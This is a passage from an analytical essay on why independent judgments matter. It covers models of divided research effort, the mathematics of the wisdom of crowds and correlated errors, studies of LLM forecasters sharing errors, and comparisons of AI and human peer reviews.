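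But suppose theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order it while granting that the colleague's 35% is just as well supported. Surely that is correct, because "this is my opinion" is a bad reason to inflict pain. But both weightings could still be reasonable, and a patient who must choose would want to know about both.

John Stuart Mill gave a different defence of dissent, which does not require the dissenter to be reasonable or right. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the popular one lacks. Even when it is wholly false, he thought, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe what they do. Preventing this requires someone to argue the unpopular opinion well, so Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them rather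 than from teachers who present them with their own refutations. A language model that adds a paragraph of counterarguments to its usual answer is more like those teachers than like someone who believes the objections.

### Dividing the work

Researchers can also benefit from pursuing different ideas when they all agree about which one is best. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. Method I is more promising than method II, so each chemist sensibly chooses method I. If it is a dead end, nobody finds the structure.

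In one version of his model, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance that the method works given unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one of the two methods can work. With N workers in all, the best number to put on method I is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

For 20 chemists, with k = 0.2, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, the formula gives about 12 on method I and 8 on method II.

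| Chemists on method I | Chemists on method II | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
| 15 | 5 | 76.0% |
| 12 | 8 | 78.5% |

The middle row shows how the chemists would divide if each cared only about winning a prize for the discovery and everyone using the successful method had an equal chance of winning it. Method I becomes crowded, so some chemists have a better chance of the prize if they leave it. Kitcher takes this as a sign that vanity and ambition can serve science better than pure devotion to the evidence.

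Nobody in the example disagrees about the facts. All 20 can believe that method I is better while eight of them work on method II, provided that someone or something assigns them to it. In real cases, people may disagree about the facts. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if they were unreasonable.

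How long can such a minority last if everyone sees everyone else's results? Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied this with a simulation of medical researchers:

1. An old treatment has a known success rate. A new one is either better or worse, and in the simulation it is in fact better.
2. Each researcher starts with a random probability that the new treatment is better.
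3. Each uses whichever treatment seems better. Using the old one reveals nothing about the new one.
4. Each sees the results of certain colleagues as well as their own, and updates by Bayes' rule.
5. The researchers repeat steps 3 and 4 until all of them have gone back to the old treatment, or all are more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

Suppose four researchers start with probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better than the old one. Only the last two try it. Each gets an unlucky result that is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse. If all four researchers see both results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Everyone is now below one half, so nobody tries the new treatment again and the group never finds out that it was better. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have stayed at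 about 0.56 and run another trial.

Zollman compared groups of researchers who all saw each other's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results. The ring groups found the better treatment more often but took longer. This matches Hedden and Raghavan's result on shared and separate records.

The benefit exists only in a narrow range of conditions. Zollman had set the success rates at 50% and 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested many other settings, running the model at least 10,000 times for each. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upwards. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates,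 the ring succeeded every time and the fully connected group 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Sharing less data therefore helps when the options are nearly equal, the group is small and each batch of data is small. Rosenstock and colleagues find something perverse in withholding data just when data are scarce. They suggest better ways to keep the search going without withholding data, such as having researchers test an unpromising option for longer or setting stricter standards for how much evidence settles a question. They still accept that a community needs some variety of belief for a while.

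Zollman's model also depends on the researchers' different starting points. If all of them began at 0.49, none would ever try the new treatment, however little they shared. A group of identical AI systems with the same slight preference for the old treatment would never try the new one either.

### Before and after the judgments are combined

Much of the conflict between these positions disappears if we distinguish disagreement before judges combine their answers from disagreement that remains afterwards. Conciliationists want people to move towards each other after comparing conclusions, not to start from the same one. Elga accepts that 99 equally reliable people should outweigh one, but only if they assessed the question independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agreement also affects what people should believe, but counts for much less when those who agree have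 copied one another.

Another of Aumann's examples makes the loss measurable. Two people treat every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, both move to 1/2. If the second person had adopted the first one's opinion, they would have agreed on 2/3 from the start, but with evidence from one toss instead of two.

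Disagreement that remains after a full exchange needs different treatment. On a question of fact, it suggests that someone has made a mistake, failed to convey some evidence, or started from a different assumption, and finding out which is usually more useful than taking the average. On a question of values, the disagreement may involve no error, but the football club must still either delete the comment or leave it up. Xu and colleagues point out that courts face the same problem, and that they issue one binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions beside it. Later courts can then consult the dissenters' reasons. A moderation system could keep Carla's reason in the same way, and developers could go further and train models on the annotators' separate labels.

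When to combine results is partly a matter of judgment. In Zollman's hard cases, the researchers pool their results too soon, but if they never pooled them, they would never settle on the better treatment. With AI systems, some of the combining may happen in training, before anyone asks a question. Models trained on much the same text and similar human preferences can answer in separate conversations and still not give independent answers, like the person who copied the first toss.

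## Why a crowd of forecasters needs independent errors

Forecasting is a good task for measuring the harm from this kind of copying, because every question eventually has an answer that anyone can score the forecasts against. Much of the theory comes from research on people. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that nearly 800 visitors to a fair had guessed the weight of an ox. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* notes that their median guess, 1,207 pounds, was within 1% of the true weight.

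Most people underestimate how much averaging forecasts reduces error, an effect researchers call the wisdom of crowds. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, told 96 adults about a committee of five who forecast attendance at film screenings. The best member was wrong by an average of 10 people per film, and the others by 20, 30, 40 and 50. When asked how wrong the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 said 30. That is right only if all five always miss in the same direction, because the errors partly cancel whenever one forecast is too high and another too low.

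### The crowd's error and its members' errors

Forecasters often answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

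Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby showed in the 1990s how the error of an averaged forecast relates to the errors of the individual forecasts. Let pᵢ be one of these forecasts, p̄ their average and y the outcome.

1. Split each member's error into two parts: pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y).
2. Square both sides: (pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − p̄)² + 2(pᵢ − p̄)(p̄ − y) + (p̄ − y)².
3. Average over all the members. The middle term vanishes, because distances above and below an average sum to zero.
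4. Rearrange what is left:

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The crowd's error equals the average member's error minus the spread of the forecasts. In their forecasting tests, Aitchison and colleagues asked whether Haley Stevens would announce before May 2025 that she was running for the US Senate in Michigan, which she did. Suppose three forecasters had put the probability of this at 90%, 60% and 30%.

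| Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Average of the column | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The average forecast is 60%, and its error is 0.16, which is the members' average error (0.22) minus the spread of their forecasts (0.06). Spread can't be negative, so by this measure the crowd's error is never larger than its members' average error.

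The crowd can do much worse than its best member, who scored 0.01 here, but it is hard to know in advance who that will be. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. In the next six months his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

### More spread does not mean more accuracy

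Under the identity, recruiting people who disagree does not necessarily reduce the crowd's error. Suppose that someone who says 0% replaces the forecaster who said 60%. The spread rises from 0.06 to 0.14, but the crowd's error also rises, from 0.16 to 0.36, because the newcomer adds more to the average individual error than to the spread.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) explains that the three quantities in the identity can't vary independently, so the identity can't show that making a crowd more diverse makes it more accurate. Douven cites forecasting data in which the physicists Sandro Reia and José Fontanari found that a wider spread went together with a larger crowd error.

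*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) disputes the idea of cancelling errors more directly. Real guesses are usually lopsided, as Galton noticed in his own data, whereas the textbook explanation assumes they scatter evenly around the truth. How lopsided they are has no meaningful relation to how wrong the crowd is. The paper concludes that cancellation can't be the general explanation for the wisdom of crowds.

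A crowd whose errors lean the same way still gains something from averaging, because averaging shrinks the part of the error that differs between members and leaves the part they share. The size of the gain varies. Mannes and colleagues collected 40 sets of numerical estimates from laboratory experiments, in which the average was 37% more accurate than the typical participant. For professional economists forecasting six US indicators, the advantage was 21%. Economists read the same statistics and commentary, so we would expect a smaller gain, although the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

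Douven answers the objection by measuring the correlation between members' errors instead of the spread of their forecasts. Suppose one forecaster says 60% whenever another says 90%, and 40% whenever the other says 10%. Their forecasts are always 30 points apart, but they favour the wrong outcome on the same questions.

### How many judges a correlated crowd is worth

Suppose that each of N judges has errors with variance σ² (the average squared distance of the errors from their own mean) and that the errors of every pair have the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

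variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

For independent judges ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/N. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges who would do as well as the correlated ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Judges asked | Effective number at ρ = 0.2 | Effective number at ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
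| No limit | 5.0 | 1.3 |

Adding judges shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/N part of the variance. The ρ part stays, so the effective number of judges never exceeds 1/ρ.

Independence can therefore matter more than skill, as the psychologist Robin Hogarth showed in 1978. If three good judges each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the error of their average has a variance of 0.85. With three worse judges, whose errors each have a variance of 1.5 but a correlation of only 0.2, that figure falls to 0.70. Negatively correlated errors help even more: the average of two judges whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 is as accurate as the average of four equally skilled judges with independent errors.

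The formula covers only the scatter of the errors. If every judge overestimates by ten points, the average is also ten points too high, however many judges there are.

People who start out independent can lose that independence when they see one another's answers. Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, had students answer the same factual questions five times. Some saw other participants' estimates between rounds, and a control group did not. Those who saw the estimates moved towards one another and became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. By the Krogh–Vedelsby identity, moving towards the average reduces the typical member's error and the spread of answers by the same amount, so the crowd's error does not change. Each person's answer may well be more accurate, but anyone who sees the narrow range of answers will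 trust it too much.

AI systems that compare their forecasts face a similar problem. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that discussion made groups of different models more accurate, but not groups made up of one model. Giving each system its own part of the evidence also worked better than giving them all the same evidence. It prevented herding, and the systems made larger revisions to their forecasts. That makes sense, since a system that has seen evidence the others have not can share that evidence as well as its forecast.

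### Three models on 568 questions

If many forecasters consult the same few AI models before they answer, they might lose their independence without ever seeing one another's estimates. The models would have to share errors, and people would have to adopt those errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro tested both conditions with questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events.

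To test whether models share errors, Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the title and background of 568 questions settled between 2019 and 2025, and asked for a probability. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. All three models also overestimated the chance of an event, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This bias adds to the problem of correlated errors, because correlation ignores the average error and averaging the three models' forecasts does not remove it.

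Some of the questions had been settled before the models finished training, so the models may have known the answers. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence. Without these questions, the mean correlation was almost the same, at 0.78, but the models' Brier scores worsened from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25, so the worst model did about as well as someone who answers 50% every time. This overcorrects, since some of the removed questions must simply have been easy. The combined forecast of Metaculus's human users scored 0.08 on all the questions and 0.10 without the flagged ones.

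Spiro tested whether people had adopted the models' errors by taking 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and comparing the human forecast from shortly before its release with the one from early 2023. The human forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the truth. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, Spiro estimated that they had moved an extra 2.3% of the distance to the models' forecasts (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%).

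This result does not show influence, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the test had just a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. The second forecast came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have made a habit of consulting it, and the models whose influence Spiro measured did not exist yet. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so they have less reason than most people to defer to a chatbot.

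The models' shared errors may have come from people. On technology questions, the models overestimated the chance of an event by 25 points, as had the human forecasters before ChatGPT. Across five topics, the models' biases and the humans' biases had a correlation of 0.87, although five topics are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Is 0.77 high for forecasters?

Spiro uses an invalid comparison between the models' 0.77 and a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people to conclude that the models' errors are roughly three to five times as correlated.

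Spiro takes the human range from the published version of the research by Mannes and colleagues, without a calculation. That research uses numerical data: people's estimates of temperatures, distances, prices and weights in experiments, and economists' forecasts of indicators such as inflation. A temperature estimate can be too high or too low. On a yes-or-no question, the outcome is either 0% or 100%, so everyone errs in the same direction. If the event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above 0% is too high.

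Suppose two people forecast a series of fair coin tosses, and both always put the chance of heads at about 50%. On a scale from 0 to 1, both forecasts are about 0.5 too low when the coin lands heads and about 0.5 too high when it lands tails. The correlation between their errors is close to 1, although the two have never met and neither has made a mistake.

It is possible to work out what correlation to expect from two good forecasters who have nothing in common except the outcome. Assume that both are calibrated, which means that the events to which they give 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Let V be the variance of the outcomes, which is the share of questions that end in yes multiplied by the share that end in no. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance of forecast and outcome equals the variance of the forecasts, so the Brier score B equals V minus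 that variance. If the outcome is the only link between the two forecasters, the covariance of their errors is B₁B₂/V. Each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of √B, and dividing by both gives

error correlation = √(B₁B₂) / V

Because V is at most 0.25, the formula gives a mean correlation of at least 0.70 for the Brier scores of Spiro's three models on the full set of questions. That is not far below the 0.77 that Spiro measured, so two independent people with the same scores would look nearly as much like a "single oracle" as the models did. Even two forecasters as accurate as the whole Metaculus community would have a correlation of at least 0.34, which is above the supposed human range.

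The calculation shows that a raw error correlation on yes-or-no questions combines shared mistakes, low accuracy and luck. It doesn't prove that the models are independent, because they were not calibrated. On the questions left after Spiro's filter, the formula gives 0.93, well above the measured 0.78. This gap doesn't show that the models are more independent than strangers, since badly calibrated forecasters add scatter of their own, which lowers the correlation. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions, with the correlation calculated in the same way.

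Another way to remove luck is to score forecasts against the true chance of an event instead of its outcome, which is how *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) defines accuracy. Someone who says 50% for a coin toss then makes no error. Outside casinos and simulations, though, nobody knows the true chance. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) also questions whether forecasters read off such a number with small independent mistakes, since they differ mainly because they have different information.

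That also affects how to read the effective number of judges. Three models whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.77 count as 1.2 independent ones (Spiro's figure of about 1.3 is the ceiling for any number of models), so averaging them removes about 15% of the variance of a single model's errors. This is correct whatever causes the correlation. But some of the remaining 85% is luck that no forecaster could have removed, and a plain average can also waste independent information. Suppose two calibrated forecasters both start at 50%, learn unrelated things, and both arrive at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who combined their evidence would say 84%.

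### Choosing and weighting the members

A more direct way to test whether a model adds anything is to put it in a team and measure how the team's score changes. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic did this and found that Grok 4 was harder to replace than models that scored better on their own.

The best team of five forecasts included two from an open model that Mantic had trained for forecasting, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5. In a separate test with continuous weights, mixing Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Adding Mantic's model gained about 2.7 points, and the best mixture gave it more than half the weight.

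All the models worked from the same research notes, which Mantic's software had gathered beforehand, so they differed only in how they read the evidence. The teams might have gained more if each model had done its own searches. However, Aitchison and colleagues picked the best of 101 teams and scored it on the same questions they had used to pick it, which biases its score upward. They also measured how much the models' forecasts differed, not how much their errors differed, so Douven's warning about spread applies to their explanation. It does not apply to the main result, since the team's score directly reflected Grok 4's value.

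Douven asked whether software could learn which models' forecasts to rely on. Fifteen models, from small ones that run on a home computer to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave probabilities for questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on events. The models could not search the web. The main test used 94 questions settled after all fifteen had finished training, so the answers could not have been in their training data. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, learned a weight for each model from 160 older questions.

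| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Plain average of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Douven found that the size of a model's weight correlated with the independence of its errors (rank correlation 0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the fifteen models received negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven concludes that the method exploits differences between the models' errors instead of just picking out the best models.

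The improvement from 0.313 to 0.241 is less impressive when compared with the row for 50%, because answering 50% to every question, without using any of the fifteen models, would have achieved seven eighths of it. The plain average did badly because the models were confident and wrong, so any method that moved forecasts towards 50% would have helped. Douven also reports a simple formula that uses only Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku and scores 0.243. But that formula can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%, so scoring close to 0.25 takes little forecasting skill, and Douven derived it partly from questions that are also in the test.

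The logistic regression does seem to add something beyond caution. Given one statement that turned out true and one that turned out false, it ranked the true one higher 63% of the time, while the plain average did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the regression beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, and with fifteen models, a rank correlation of 0.48 or stronger in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. These results weakly support weighting models by independence, and Aitchison and colleagues' result is a better reason to think it works.

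Leaked answers can badly distort such studies, because models that remember an outcome look like skilled forecasters who agree. On Douven's full set of 208 questions, many of them settled before some of the models finished training, the small models' averaged forecast had a Brier score 36% higher than the large models'. On the 94 clean questions, the gap was 9%.

### AI crowds against human crowds

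In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions from a live tournament. They could not statistically distinguish its accuracy from that of 925 human forecasters. But Douven's models did far worse than people. On the 208 questions, their average scored 0.27, where lower is better, while the betting price on Manifold in August 2025, when the newest model finished training, scored 0.13.

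Douven attributes the difference to the two human crowds. The tournament entrants were mostly amateurs who each gave one forecast. Traders on a market choose the questions they know about, see the current price and bet again when they learn something. They did very well even though they were far from independent, since everyone could see what everyone else thought. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, but traders earn money by knowing something the price does not yet reflect, and earn nothing by merely following it.

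The AI systems in current tournaments search for evidence and forecast much better than models answering from memory. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In 2025, the writer and forecaster Robert de Neufville argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first.

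Metaculus also runs a regular match between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team made up of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals', where 0 means level:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
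| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from zero. Individually, however, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. So either the bots gained more from combining their forecasts than one might expect if they all made the same mistakes, or the professionals gained less.

Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, far below the ten best. The score alone can't show whether overlapping errors or weak members were responsible, but the formula for the effective number suggests that both matter. If the correlation were 0.77, as it was for Spiro's models, ten bots would be equivalent to 1.26 independent ones and 274 would be equivalent to 1.30. The other 264 would add almost no new information to offset their worse forecasts.

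People may be a better source of errors that differ from the bots'. According to Metaculus, the professionals gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the Super Bowl in 2025, mainly because he had gone in the two previous years and was close to Donald Trump. The bots gave 20%, with one citing the lack of any public report that he was going, and he did not attend. On a question about youth unemployment in China, the professionals expected the usual seasonal fall after a sharp rise in July, while the bots correctly forecast that the rise might continue.

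Both examples favour the bots, and Metaculus chose them because the two sides disagreed, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. But they show people and bots going wrong for different reasons, which is what a mixed team needs. In a preregistered experiment described in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, people forecast more accurately with an AI assistant, even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. The experiment could not establish why. The assistant's errors may have differed from the person's own, or using it may just have made people think about the question for longer.

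## What a second peer reviewer adds

Journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper, recommend accepting or rejecting it, and list its faults. Unlike with a forecast, nobody ever learns whether their verdict was correct. Reviewers can disagree about the verdict or about the faults. Two reviewers of a drug trial could both recommend rejection, one because it has no control group and the other because it uses the wrong statistical test. Two others might both notice the missing control group but disagree on the verdict, because one thinks it fatal and the other thinks it forgivable in a pilot study.

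A missing control group is a fault even if only one reviewer mentions it, so an editor can't average criticisms the way they average scores. The right measure of a panel's criticisms is therefore coverage, the share of the paper's real faults that at least one reviewer reports. Since nobody has the full list of faults, researchers usually count how many different problems the reviewers raise, or how many of one reviewer's points another also makes.

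In 1990, Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg reported that two independent human reviews of the same paper typically had no critical point in common. A second reviewer therefore usually adds new criticisms, but the lack of overlap can also mean that each reviewer is missing many faults, because reviewers who each notice a few of many faults will seldom notice the same ones. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had planted.

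### How much of the verdict is luck?

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, reviews full papers and has measured how often reviewers disagree about whether to accept them. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers gave about a tenth of the submissions to two committees working separately. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analyses the second.

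| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that went to both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement to expect from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but a second run of the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Some of these were close calls, and the 2021 disagreement falls to 16% if a borderline decision counts as agreement with the neighbouring one. Agreement was worst on the papers that committees liked most. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the shared papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were chosen by both. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so agreement within a panel that has discussed a paper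 is weaker evidence than it looks.

Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After the organisers corrected for harshness, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

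Even that estimate may overstate how much reviewers agree. If it were right, the average scores of two committees of three reviewers should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The measured correlations were 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, which imply that the shared part of a single reviewer's score is only about 30%.

If AI reviewers replaced disagreement with agreement, something of value could be lost, because some of the disagreement between human reviewers is probably not chance. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, the philosopher Carole Lee argues that low agreement isn't necessarily damning, since some disagreement between experts is appropriate. Reviewers can weigh novelty against rigour differently, much as Christensen's two doctors weighed simplicity against fit. We can't tell from the NeurIPS figures how much of the disagreement is of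 this kind, since "the reviewer's own opinion" covers both a considered view and a bad mood. But carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, co-authors ranked their own joint papers, which they had presumably read, and disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

The objection is much weaker when applied to the faults reviewers find. A missing control group is a fault no matter which reviewer happens to notice it. A second reviewer who points it out helps the author, even if that reviewer's score is little better than a guess.

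### Better reviews, worse panels

Kim and colleagues compared human and AI reviews by looking at individual criticisms rather than scores. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own fields. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each read the same manuscript as the human reviewers, along with any supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publishers' sites. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism with top marks on all three counted as "fully positive".

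| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive | Number of fully positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% | 544 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 260 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 236 |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% | 244 |

GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but its correct points were more often important. The percentages hide a difference in quantity, which the last column shows. The researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while the top-rated humans had no limit and made more than twice as many. So an author got about twice as many fully positive points from the best human as from GPT-5.2, and nearly as many from the worst. Percentages favour a short list of major points over a long one that also includes minor points such as typos. It is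 unknown whether GPT-5.2 could keep up its success rate over ten criticisms.

To measure repetition, Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as the same if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. For example, two reviewers who say that Figure 2 lacks error bars are making the same criticism, even if they cite different evidence, but an objection to the figure's colours would count as a different one. Another model, GPT-5.4, made these comparisons, and its answers matched human judgments on 93% of a test set.

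The match rates of 20.9% for two AI reviewers and 3.4% for two humans are percentages of all possible pairings of a criticism from one review with a criticism from the other, so they depend on the length of the reviews. Two identical lists of four points would match in 4 of 16 pairs, or 25%, and two identical lists of nine would match in 9 of 81, or 11%. The AI reviews averaged about four points and the human reviews about nine. Adjusted for length, the AI reviewers repeated each other closer to three times as much as the humans did, rather than six times. The AI rate is also close to the 25% expected from complete repetition between four-point reviews.

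One AI reviewer made 26.9% of the points that the human reviewers made, and three AI reviewers together made 46.3%. If each had found the human points independently, three would have reached 61% and two would have reached 47%, so the three AI reviewers covered about as much as two independent ones would have. Not all of the shortfall comes from the models' similarity, because any three reviewers would tend to find the faults that are easy to spot.

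The AI reviewers were better at locating problems than at identifying them. Together they criticised 83.0% of the parts of papers that the humans criticised, but they made the same criticism less than half the time. Sometimes their criticisms overlooked normal practice in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. A physicist pointed out that the collaboration at CERN keeps that material internal and doesn't expect authors to publish it. An editor who received the same complaint from three AI reviewers might well mistake it for expert consensus.

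Replacing just one human with an AI did little harm. A second human also made 25.8% of the points in another human's review, and an AI made 27.1%. Human and AI criticisms matched in 5.1% of pairs, which is close to the rate between two humans, although the confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 9.0%. About a quarter of the AI points appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. Some came from reading the paper's code, which human reviewers often skip.

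AI reviewers could be better than human reviewers individually but worse together. Suppose each human finds five real faults, and no two humans find the same one. Each AI finds seven, but five of those are the same for every AI. Two humans would then find ten different faults, while two AIs would find at most nine.

| Panel | Faults in each review | Different faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |
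| Three AI reviewers | 7, 7, 7 | 11 |
| Two humans and one AI reviewer | 5, 5, 7 | 17 |

Each AI review is better than any of the human reviews, but the panel of three AI reviewers finds the fewest faults. An editor who replaced the human reviewers with AIs one at a time, checking only that each new review was better than the old one, would approve every replacement. The panel would find more faults after the first replacement, but fewer than it originally did once all three reviewers were AIs.

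### Are real reviews becoming more alike?

Kim and colleagues generated their AI reviews under controlled conditions. Real reviewers use different models and instructions, and many use AI only to tidy their prose, so their reviews might stay more varied. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, looked for repetition in more than 500,000 reviews that conferences and journals had actually received. The measure is critique overlap:

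critique overlap = problems that both reviews raise / problems in the shorter list

If one reviewer raises four problems, another raises eight, and they have one in common, the overlap is 25%. An overlap of 100% means the longer list contains everything in the shorter one. The largest rise was at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, whose 2027 reviews became public in November 2026.

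| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average critique overlap | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.92 | 18.98 |
| New problems that a third review adds | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Overlap nearly doubled, but the effect on authors was modest. About 75% of the points in a third review were still new, compared with 85% the year before. Authors may have lost more from having fewer reviews. The papers in the sample averaged 3.9 reviews in 2026 and 3.1 in 2027, and losing 0.8 of a review per paper is worse than losing two thirds of a new problem from each third review.

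Overlap also rose at ICML (from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026), at the F1000 and PLOS journals, and slightly at NeurIPS. To see whether AI was responsible, Gusev used MELD, a program that estimates whether a model wrote or edited a text. Among reviews of the same ICLR paper in 2026 and 2027, pairs in which MELD flagged both reviews overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than pairs in which it flagged neither. In the journals the gap was 5.4 points. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI users receive papers with more obvious faults.

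Gusev checked two other explanations for the gap. One was that a model's style makes reviews look more alike. When a model rewrote human reviews from before 2023 and kept their points, measured overlap rose by only 0.5 to 0.9 points. The other was that MELD flags reviewers who had raised common complaints all along. Among reviews from before ChatGPT, those with high MELD scores overlapped no more than the others, and in 2020 they overlapped less.

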